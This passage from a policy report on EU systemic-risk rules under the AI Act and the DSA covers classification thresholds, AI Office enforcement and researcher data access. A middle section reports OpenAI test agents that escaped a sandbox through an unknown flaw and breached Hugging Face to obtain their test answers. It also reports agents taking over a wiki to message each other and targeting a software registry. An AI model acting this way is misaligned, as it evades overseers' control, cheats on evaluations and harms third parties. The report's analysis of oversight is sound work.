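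xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It thereby accepted the list of systemic risks while rejecting the parts on transparency and copyright. This doesn't settle how it must treat sexual images of real people. Such images are among the examples a signatory has to draw on, and Hacker and colleagues call Grok's production of them on X "a nearly perfect example" of the risks that arise when a model is part of a large platform. But less advanced models can make them too, which gives a provider room to argue that they are not specific to high-impact capabilities.

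Meta said in February 2025, five months before the final text existed, that it would not sign the Code, although Corporate Europe Observatory describes this as a refusal unless the Code changed significantly. A conditional refusal would have given Meta leverage, because the Commission needed the big providers' signatures for the Code to look successful. One civil society participant predicted that without them it would be "a joke". Nemitz and Oueslati argue that treating signatures as the measure of success let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. The third draft weakened several provisions, but Meta still declined to sign in July, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the Act.

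Meta's refusal to sign the Code did not release it from Article 55. Meta must show by other means that it assesses and reduces systemic risks, and the AI Office can compare its methods with the Code. But the Code's list does not bind Meta. Google, as a signatory, must assess harmful manipulation because the Code names it. Meta can still argue from the Act's definition that a particular form of manipulation is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and the AI Office would have to answer that argument.

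## How the AI Office decides which models and risks count

Under the AI Act, Google and Meta have to assess systemic risks only if one of their models counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Disputes about the Code's list of risks or the meaning of "specific" matter only once a model is classified this way. The classification usually begins with an estimate of how much computing the training requires, which a company can make before the model exists.

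### From arithmetic to a legal category

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication.

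A common estimate multiplies 6 by the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training data). For each parameter and token, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

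That is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the result is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies. The formula covers only the main training run, but the Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a little over 10²⁴ further operations would take the smaller run past the threshold too.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long before a training run of this size, so under Recital 112 they should know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold.

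When it notifies the Commission, the provider can try to rebut the presumption with well-supported arguments that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company might argue that an inefficient training run left its model far behind the best ones. If the Commission is not convinced, the classification stands. Providers will probably make such arguments more often, because the standard for "high-impact" rises with the best models while the threshold stays at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

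The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, because the provider failed to report it or because a model below the threshold seems equally capable or influential. In doing so, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computing used and the types of input and output. The annex also covers test results, autonomy, access to tools, the number of registered users and reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

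Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act for locating systemic risk in a single component. The criteria on reach partly address this, because the Commission could use them to designate a mid-range model on which thousands of European firms had built products. The provider would then have to assess "systemic risks", but the Act's definition still ties these to high-impact capabilities, so the provider could accept the designation and argue that it has almost nothing to assess.

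Outside experts can start this process through the scientific panel. The Commission selects the panel's members, who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The alert must give reasons, but the Commission does not have to act on them, so the panel mostly influences what the Commission considers. Unlike most outside experts, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider when the panel needs it for its work. No alert had become public by early December 2026.

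The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission doesn't seem to have published one yet, so outsiders can't easily tell which models the AI Office supervises under these rules.

### What the threshold misses

Training compute is a poor guide to capability when developers find more efficient methods. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. Training a trillion-parameter model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the threshold. Yet the model may perform as well as an older one trained with several times as much compute.

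The threshold also leaves out capability gains after training. A model can do much more if its developer gives it extra time to reason or connects it to software that browses the web and runs code. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more broadly that the Act assumes AI systems have fairly stable risks and clear boundaries, and that this assumption does not fit agents, which pursue complex goals with little human supervision.

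The threshold also does not reflect how many people a model affects. A model just below it could help sort job applications across Europe without its provider having to notify anyone, unless other evidence showed that the model had high-impact capabilities.

Recital 111 calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Testing capabilities directly might predict risk better than a numerical threshold, but the tests would come later and give providers more to dispute.

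The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council object. The Act requires a change when one is needed to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission decides when that is the case. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July 2026, and the Digital Omnibus did not change it. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre has published six reports relevant to how the Act regulates these models. The reports could support a revision, but they are not a proposal for one.

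Even a small change to the threshold could have large effects. If the Commission doubled it, the presumption would no longer cover the model at 1.2 × 10²⁵, even though nobody had reassessed its risks.

### What a classified provider writes

A provider that has signed the Code must write two main documents. Its safety and security framework describes how the provider manages systemic risk in general. A model report applies the framework to a particular model and explains why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. The provider sends both to the AI Office, and the report is normally due by the time the model reaches the market.

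A company has considerable influence through its framework, which sets out how much risk is too much. Under the Code, signatories define tiers of risk and largely choose the boundaries themselves. For cyber offence, one company might set a critical tier at the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. Another might set it at helping a skilled attacker work faster. Both would be assessing the risk named in the Code, but the second would respond at a much lower level of capability.

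The model report also covers the provider's search for risks beyond the four on the Code's mandatory list. External evaluators may test the model, but the AI Act has no equivalent of the published DSA audits.

The Commission can influence these documents by explaining how it reads the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. A framework must allocate four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers priorities and a detailed checklist. The checklist is not law, but a company that ignores it should expect questions. It covers how companies organise themselves and does not settle which harms count.

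### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies whose turnover exceeds €500 million. That percentage is half the maximum under the DSA.

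Commentators disagree about whether the Commission can keep a dangerous model off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) lists blocking market access among the new powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer interviewed by MLex (2026), says that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that the most it can do is impose fines. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. So the power exists, but Scannell has a point, because a company willing to pay the fine might leave its model online.

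The AI Office began with requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the first ones to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, says only that they went out that week. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The topics that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen mentioned then closely match those of the August requests, so the reported investigation may not be a later step.

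Reports also differ on how many companies received questions about safety. MLex mentions requests to more than 30 AI companies, but Euractiv explains that these were about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about security, but she did not name the developers. Mätzler likewise reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their duties under Article 55.

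According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor the use of released models. Most of this concerns keeping control of a model. The topics she described do not include discrimination, privacy or mental health. The full requests are not public, so this is weak evidence of the AI Office's priorities. Still, providers will probably put more work into subjects the regulator asks about first.

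The AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

The AI Office has few people to study the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people when the powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times later put the AI safety unit at about 40. Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. As far as is publicly known, the Office had not completed a formal evaluation, ordered corrective measures or fined a model provider by early December 2026.

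### Who first named the risk in the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a powerful unreleased model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

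The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to their test. Apparently nobody had told them to do this.

The account of the incident developed over about two months:

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had carried out a significant breach |
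| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were its own and had escaped an internal test |
| 22 July | Press | The breach was "unprecedented" and raised fears of rogue agents |
| Late August | AI Office | Leading developers had to answer questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring |
| Early September | Lawmakers | The Act might need an update if it did not cover models in testing |
| Early September | Commission | Internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market |

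Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to say publicly that the attacker was an AI agent. OpenAI then revealed that it had lost control of its own models during a test. The next day, Euronews' *'Unprecedented': OpenAI model autonomously hacked another AI company* (2026) presented the case as a warning about rogue agents. OpenAI also reported the breach to the AI Office, but the Office did not take its first public enforcement step until a month later.

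None of them invented the risk category, since the Code had listed both cyber offence and loss of control a year earlier, and OpenAI was running the test because it already regarded cyberattacks as a danger. The incident mainly changed ideas about when the risk begins. Much of the debate over the Code was about what people might do with a released model, but this harm occurred during a company's testing.

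That timing matters because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a test counts as real-world testing when a model escapes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission should clarify its reading as soon as possible. Lagodinsky argued that lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption covered such cases.

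The Commission replied that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky objected that this "is not enough for legal certainty", and such uncertainty does make it hard for companies to plan.

Good arguments support the Commission's reading. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of their potentially serious effects. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, an NGO concerned with risks from advanced AI, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" whenever an experimental agent gets out.

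However, a recital can't cancel an exemption, and OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible was never released. This defence is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the Commission confirmed its broader reading in a formal decision, providers would have to treat risks from powerful internal models as systemic before any customer had used those models.

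### Can the regulator judge what it cannot see?

The Hugging Face breach became public because the victim noticed it and OpenAI then explained it. In other incidents, the AI Office seems more dependent on what providers notice and choose to report.

OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages there to communicate with one another. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in early September that OpenAI had filed a report but would not give the filing date. The date matters because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

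Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later that month, says OpenAI did not report the wiki case. The spokesperson's confirmation is better evidence that a report existed by then, but it doesn't show that the report was on time.

Euractiv's main finding is about RubyGems, an online software registry. Security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May. The Commission confirmed that it had received no formal incident report. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

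Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which the word "serious" allows. The Code gives providers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no demonstrable harm. So the provider is usually the first to decide whether such behaviour is an incident, much as a platform decides what to put in its DSA assessment.

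To make reporting easier, the Commission published a template in November 2025 and clarified that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may help when a company fears punishment, but not when it has failed to notice what its agents are doing.

Arnold and Llerena expect the knowledge gap between companies and governments to grow, because developers will often use their most capable models internally first, with fewer safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, outsiders did not know how secure the sandbox was, what incentives the agents had received or how long OpenAI took to detect the attack. This makes it difficult to tell whether the breach resulted mainly from unusual capabilities or from a badly secured test. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act relies heavily on industry self-regulation and that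 governments struggle to provide the expertise needed to govern agents.

But the AI Office can now demand answers to such questions, and a company that supplies incomplete information risks a fine. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the 36 people do not have to do all the work themselves.

The AI Office is also exploring "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators would spend an extended period at a provider with access similar to an employee's, including to internal models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on the idea in January 2027. Topics include what evaluators could publish and when a provider could delay or redact their findings. Such evaluators might discover a risk that the provider had left out of its report. The AI Office is still consulting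 on the idea and has not said that it will require such access.

Judging by the record so far, the AI Office's dependence on providers outweighs its powers. Its only public enforcement steps have been to ask companies to explain themselves, and outsiders uncovered the wiki and RubyGems cases. However, its powers are only four months old, and enforcement of the DSA also started slowly.

Unreleased models are harder to investigate than TikTok, where officials could see what the service showed people. An unreleased model has no public version to examine, so the AI Office needs the provider's cooperation or must formally demand access. Its power to demand access may depend on whether using a model internally counts as placing it on the market.

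## How researchers and civil society get risks recognised

The outside researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German-language wiki could publish what they found, but they couldn't make the company explain or change anything. Most researchers and NGOs are in the same position under both laws. Their findings affect what systemic risk means in practice only when somebody with a duty or a power adopts them, such as a platform writing its assessment or the Commission building a case.

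Researchers and civil society groups first need evidence, much of which companies do not publish. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get it. They apply directly to the company under Article 40(12) for data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts and like counts. For internal data, they must become vetted researchers under Article 40(4), which requires a Digital Services Coordinator to approve both the people and the project.

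### From application to data

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin NGO that studies the social effects of algorithms, made one of the first applications for internal data when the procedure started in late October 2025. It wanted to know how Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, affect news websites. Readers who are satisfied with a summary may never open the article behind it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the NGO asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the Overview. If visits collapse, publishers lose the income that pays for reporting, which AlgorithmWatch considers a systemic risk to media pluralism.

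An application like this goes through five steps:

1. The researchers apply to the coordinator in their own country, which forwards the application with a non-binding opinion, or directly to the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base. AlgorithmWatch applied in Germany, but Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán decides on requests to Google.
2. The deciding coordinator checks seven criteria, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, request only what they need, contribute to the understanding of systemic risk in the EU and promise to publish their results free of charge. NGOs that do non-profit scientific research can qualify.
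3. The coordinator refuses the application or sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. Coordinators have 80 working days to get this far.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on only two grounds: it doesn't have the data, or handing it over would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide. Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* adds that the company can also ask for mediation.
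5. The company provides the data on terms that the coordinator sets. Companies may suggest how researchers should get access, but under the delegated regulation on EUR-Lex these suggestions don't bind the coordinator.

At the fourth step, a company can't object that the project has nothing to do with systemic risk. If it thinks the researcher isn't entitled to any data, it may have to challenge the reasoned request under Irish broadcasting law, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson. If the Irish coordinator refuses an application, the applicant has 14 days to ask for a review under the *Broadcasting Act 2009*. Griffin points out in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* that either kind of dispute could lead a court to rule on what Article 34 covers.

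### How the test defines risk

A coordinator needs some idea of what systemic risks are to decide whether a project contributes to understanding them. If it approves a project on an unfamiliar harm, later applicants can cite the approval. If it refuses because it doesn't consider the harm systemic, researchers may never get the evidence that would have shown otherwise. The test can become circular, because researchers may need internal data to find out how widespread a harm is but must present it as a systemic risk to get that data.

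Getting a risk recognised is easier when the law or a regulator has already named the subject. AlgorithmWatch could rely on Article 34, which mentions media pluralism as part of freedom of expression and information. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe a similar advantage in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team applied to study how people made money from political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They presented this as a risk to elections, and the Commission's own investigation of TikTok supported their argument. Coimisiún na Meán still refused the application on five of the seven criteria, but the link to systemic risk is not among the five the paper lists. A team studying whether TikTok makes everyday political debate more hostile would have had less to cite.

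Applicants for data access also have a reason to stretch the concept of systemic risk. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers*, by a research centre on free expression in Buenos Aires, expects them to interpret the listed risks creatively to obtain as much data as possible. One suggestion at the workshop Jóźwiak describes was to accept this and use a broad concept for data access but a narrower one, with benchmarks, for companies' own assessments. That makes practical sense, because researchers have to explore unconfirmed harms, whereas companies need to know what they must do. But Article 40(4) refers back to the risks in Article 34, so data access and company assessments depend on the same words.

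The Commission has already rejected one narrow version of the systemic-risk test in its December 2025 decision against X. It fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. This access also requires a link to systemic risk. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses a redacted copy of the decision that a committee of the US House of Representatives published.

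X accepted only research that was "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU. It also argued that a study of how bad actors use X was not about systemic risk, because it did not concern the "structural and operational systems characteristics" of the service. That argument is hard to reconcile with X's 2026 risk assessment, which blames synthetic sexual images mainly on users.

The Commission replied that use and content matter as well as design. Researchers may also study other countries if that helps to explain risks in the EU, so someone who collects posts about elections worldwide to understand how European elections are manipulated can qualify. The Commission accepted qualitative and quantitative studies, small and large, from many disciplines. The decision is addressed only to X, but a coordinator would now find it awkward to apply a much narrower test.

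### Many applications, no approvals

By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications for internal data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, and the subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. No researcher had obtained access by then, according to a Commission official (reported in Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September, coordinators had still not approved any application, according to a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (summarised in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

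The normal deadline, 80 working days from 19 May, fell in early September. All 49 applications had therefore been refused or withdrawn, or were still undecided after it passed.

The Commission did not say how many applications were refused, but at least two were. One was from Goanta and Iamnitchi, who applied through the Netherlands. Germany's coordinator reported the other in June, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026). It had forwarded three applications to Ireland, which had refused one and not yet decided the other two. Six more applicants in Germany had withdrawn because they could use the simpler procedure for public data.

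Goanta and Iamnitchi acknowledge that they failed to prove they worked at universities, because they submitted documents in a language the Irish coordinator doesn't accept. They also gave too little detail on their independence, data security, choice of data and publication plans. They had prepared the application like a request for research funding, and now advise others to treat it as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security experts from the start. They applied on the first possible day, before much of the guidance existed, so later applicants may do better.

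It is unclear what became of AlgorithmWatch's request. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote in early September that the NGO was already using its vetted-researcher access to study AI Overviews. If coordinators had approved nobody by mid-September, it can only have applied for that access. The Bundesnetzagentur doesn't name applicants, so the request may have been one of the two open cases or the one that Ireland refused. AlgorithmWatch seems unlikely to have withdrawn it and used public data instead, because Google doesn't publish how many people leave a search without clicking.

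Delay can make research useless for its original purpose. AlgorithmWatch tried to request data on chatbots in February 2024, about four months before the European Parliament elections, but the procedure for requesting internal data did not start until 20 months later.

Researchers can already get access to public data to some extent, though the company makes the first decision on each application. Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. X granted none in the first five months after the duty began and accepted 4.7% in May 2024, according to Marsh and Seiling. It had three employees working on applications part-time. The Commission has since made clear that X can't use its terms of service to stop qualified researchers from scraping (collecting public data with their own software). With no internal data available, scraping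 probably remains one of the best sources of independent evidence.

### Other ways to challenge AI Overviews

A few weeks before its data request, AlgorithmWatch had joined other NGOs, associations and media organisations in a complaint to the German coordinator. In its own tests in September 2025, several of Google's AI Overviews still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany, four months after he had left office. Later tests produced fewer Overviews on political subjects. AlgorithmWatch suggests that Google may have reacted to the complaint but admits that the company may have had other reasons.

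Campaigners had also tried competition law. In June 2025, the British legal NGO Foxglove and two groups representing publishers and web businesses filed a complaint, *Google's Interference with Freedom of Speech and Consumer Access to News* (2025). They asked the EU and the UK's competition authority for urgent measures to stop Google from using web content for AI Overviews without letting publishers opt out.

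The Italian newspaper publishers' federation filed a third complaint. In April 2026 the complaint led Italy's coordinator, AGCOM, to ask the Commission to assess AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode under the DSA, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026). The referral doesn't oblige the Commission to open a case, but it put the risk to media pluralism before the only authority that can enforce Article 34. Neither the complaint nor the referral required Google's internal data.

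The publishers' involvement also affects how others understand the risk. Their main concern is lost traffic, which an opt-out or a payment from Google might solve. Neither would help a reader who is told the wrong person is chancellor, an error AlgorithmWatch included in its complaint.

### What outsiders can do under the AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of the DSA's Article 40. Outside researchers can test a released model through its public interface, download models whose weights are available and read what providers choose to publish. This can reveal a lot, as shown by the study of prejudice against African American English that CDT used in the debate over the Code. But researchers can't demand a provider's training data or internal test results, so they may be able to show that a model is biased but not whether the provider knew.

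Researchers and civil society groups need an invitation for deeper access. A provider may hire them as external evaluators, or the AI Office may appoint them as experts. They can also try to interest the scientific panel, which can ask the Commission to demand information. Under the DSA, they can seek access to some AI products because Article 40 covers features of designated services, such as AI Overviews, and will cover ChatGPT's search function from January 2027.

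The Act's complaint procedure is also of limited use to NGOs. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, but these mostly national bodies mainly supervise finished AI systems. For general-purpose models, Article 89 gives a formal right of complaint to downstream providers, the firms that build products on another company's model. If a model used in recruitment software marks down job applications written in a minority dialect, the firm selling the software can file a formal complaint about the model provider with the AI Office, but the rejected applicants, or an NGO acting for them, can only write to the Office informally.

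Employees may be better placed than either, since they can know about a problem before the model is on the market. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and the AI Office has had an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. A report may still expose its source, because a company under investigation usually sees the evidence against it. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked the Commission to better protect third parties who provide information. That draft covers AI systems, not the separate duties for general-purpose models, but informants face much the same danger in both cases.

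Civil society also has a place in the advisory forum, which Article 67 creates to advise the Commission and the member states' AI Board. The forum must also include industry, start-ups and academics, and balance commercial and non-commercial interests. It writes opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them, and neither has to follow its advice. Civil society is still guaranteed a seat, and NGOs had no such guarantee when the experts drafted the Code.

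### Complaints, consultations and critiques under the DSA

Under the DSA, an organisation can complain to a national coordinator on a user's behalf. The German coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Most concerned poorly explained restrictions on accounts or content, decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and reporting tools that were hard to use. These are individual grievances, but hundreds of similar ones could reveal a systemic problem, such as a platform's moderation making more mistakes in one language, though only if somebody looks for the pattern. The Bundesnetzagentur sends most of its complaints about very large platforms to Ireland. It also asks German organisations for information when the Commission investigates a platform, and recently did so in the Grok case.

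Recital 90 of the DSA says that companies should involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society in their risk assessments, but a recital creates no duty of its own. Participants in Jóźwiak's workshop found only vague references to consultation in the first reports. Griffin adds that the company decides whom to invite, which risks to discuss and how to phrase the questions. For example, a platform that asks child protection groups how to improve its parental controls will get useful advice, but it will probably not hear whether it should stop ranking videos by viewing time.

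Regulators consult researchers and civil society more regularly. The Commission holds private meetings with selected NGOs, and the Bundesnetzagentur has a permanent advisory committee with members from academia and civil society. Jóźwiak's participants found the Commission willing to learn, but they wanted it to explain how it uses the input it receives. Some also worried that researchers who help regulators too readily will become an extension of them and lose the independence to criticise their priorities.

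Lawsuits can force a company to respond when consultation does not. The campaign group Democracy Reporting International and the German civil rights organisation GFF sued X for public data on the 2025 German election, including the reach, likes and shares of posts. A court in Berlin initially ordered X to provide the data. After X objected, the two groups ended the case for procedural reasons, leaving only a dispute over legal costs.

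Public criticism is the tool that takes the fewest resources. Companies don't have to reply to reviews such as those by ECNL and by Liberties and EPD, but the reviews show regulators and journalists where to look. Producing one still takes weeks of reading. Scott and Jahangir have made their search tool public, so a small NGO can now connect an AI assistant to a library of assessments and audits, ask a question and get passages with page references. This makes it much easier to check what a company wrote, though not whether it is true.

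### When outside evidence enters a finding

Outsiders clearly influenced the Commission's decision against X. The decision drew on exchanges and interviews with more than 20 researchers and experts, and cited many of the complaints that researchers had made about X for years. Marsh leads research at AlgorithmWatch and Seiling coordinates a project that monitors data access, so both had an interest in the result. But the Commission also had internal documents from X that confirmed much of what applicants had said. Without the researchers, the Commission might still have concluded that X's procedure was slow, but it would have found it much harder to show how X used a narrow idea of systemic risk to reject applicants.

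Outside evidence also played a part in the Commission's preliminary findings on children under 13 who use Facebook and Instagram. According to Sarah K., the Commission faulted Meta's risk assessment for not adequately considering external evidence about how many such children there are and how vulnerable they are. If the final decision confirms this, published research will carry more weight under Article 34, because companies will need a reason for rejecting a study.

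It is much harder to tell when the Commission itself ignores evidence. It announces most steps in short press releases and rarely explains what it did with evidence that led to no action. The Board for Digital Services is similarly vague about the contributions to its yearly report. An NGO that hears nothing can't know whether officials found its evidence weak, considered another case more urgent or never read it. While the Code of Practice was being drafted, by contrast, rights organisations could at least see that the experts had taken discrimination off the mandatory list, and could read why.

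Griffin is sceptical even of the evidence that officials use. Research on other kinds of regulation suggests that studies become influential mostly because political actors find them useful, and a regulator may cite academics to make a political choice look technical. This would matter less in the X case, which was mainly about whether the company had followed the law, than in a case about polarisation, where someone has to decide what good debate looks like.

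### Who can afford to take part

All these channels take money or work. X offered researchers data equivalent to a subscription it sells to anyone for $5,000 or more a month, although the Commission has now ruled such charges unlawful where researchers have no free alternative. Applying for internal data is free, but Weller lists a data management plan, a data protection assessment and recognised security standards among the requirements. A team comparing three platforms has to apply three times. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these are still so superficial that applicants partly have to guess what to ask for.

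The groups that can manage this are mostly in the richer countries of northern and western Europe. According to Griffin, they dominate the conferences and policy discussions on the DSA, and academic research also favours the larger and wealthier member states, whose universities have more money. Even the rejected study of the Romanian election came from two Dutch universities. Article 34(2) requires companies to consider regional and linguistic differences, but if no organisation in a small country can afford to document how badly a platform moderates posts in its language, the company may never have to explain the problem.

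Groups within the same country also differ in their ability to get a risk recognised. Specialised digital rights groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch know the law, the technology and the officials. An organisation of disabled people or migrants may know much more about a particular harm but have no lawyer or data scientist to present it. Trade unions, which represent many more people than most digital rights groups, hardly feature in these discussions.

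Funding can affect what even the well-connected organisations work on. Many NGOs depend on governments, technology companies or foundations with corporate ties, and academics often need outside grants or data. Griffin argues that companies can influence research without anyone behaving unethically, by supporting the subjects that threaten them least. For example, a platform might fund valuable research into detecting fake accounts but not a study of its ranking system. Some European campaigners have also faced measures by the US government.

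Researchers and civil society groups that do get a hearing are under pressure to talk about technical risk. An NGO may believe that companies should not be allowed to profit from holding children's attention for as long as possible. Officials and platform staff will probably ask how large the effect is, which feature causes it and what change would reduce it. In answering them, the NGO may end up proposing a reminder to take a break instead of challenging the business model. Griffin fears that this shuts out more radical ideas and the people who hold them. But regulators have a legitimate reason to ask these questions, since they must defend a fine in court. The Commission's case on TikTok's feed also shows that technical evidence can support a challenge to the business model itself.

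### Making neglect expensive

Michael Power's idea of secondary risk, the risk to the company itself, supports a more optimistic view. In an example Griffin quotes, a business stops asking whether it should employ children and asks instead whether customers might find out and damage its brand. On this view, outsiders don't have to persuade a platform that a harm matters if they can make it likely that neglecting the harm will cost the platform money. They can do this by helping a regulator, going to court or interesting a newspaper.

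This fits the evidence on Meta and X quite well, since neither company had to share its critics' values. The possibility of exposure can also work, because a company that expects someone to check its assessment has a reason to write a better one. The NGOs that in October 2025 requested daily lists of the most viral posts in every EU country seem to have understood this. AlgorithmWatch announced in advance that the NGOs were prepared to challenge a refusal.

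The drawback is that companies then concentrate on harms likely to embarrass them. Griffin suggests that media interest may be one reason for the Commission's growing attention to child safety. Children need protection, but faulty moderation in a language few journalists speak could also do serious harm, with almost no consequences for the platform.

A company can also reduce its secondary risk by making itself harder to study. X rejected most of the researchers who applied for public data. It was fined €40 million for withholding the data, more than two years after its duty to provide access began. If the data would have revealed a serious failure in its risk management, which can bring a larger fine, withholding it might still have been cheaper.

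## What courts can settle, and whether the delegation is lawful

X has asked the EU's General Court, which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, to annul the fine it received partly for withholding data from researchers. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. These two courts can overrule everyone else who interprets systemic risk, but only when somebody brings them a suitable case. So far they have mostly decided which companies fall under the DSA's strictest rules, not whether a company assessed its risks properly.

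### How a case reaches the judges

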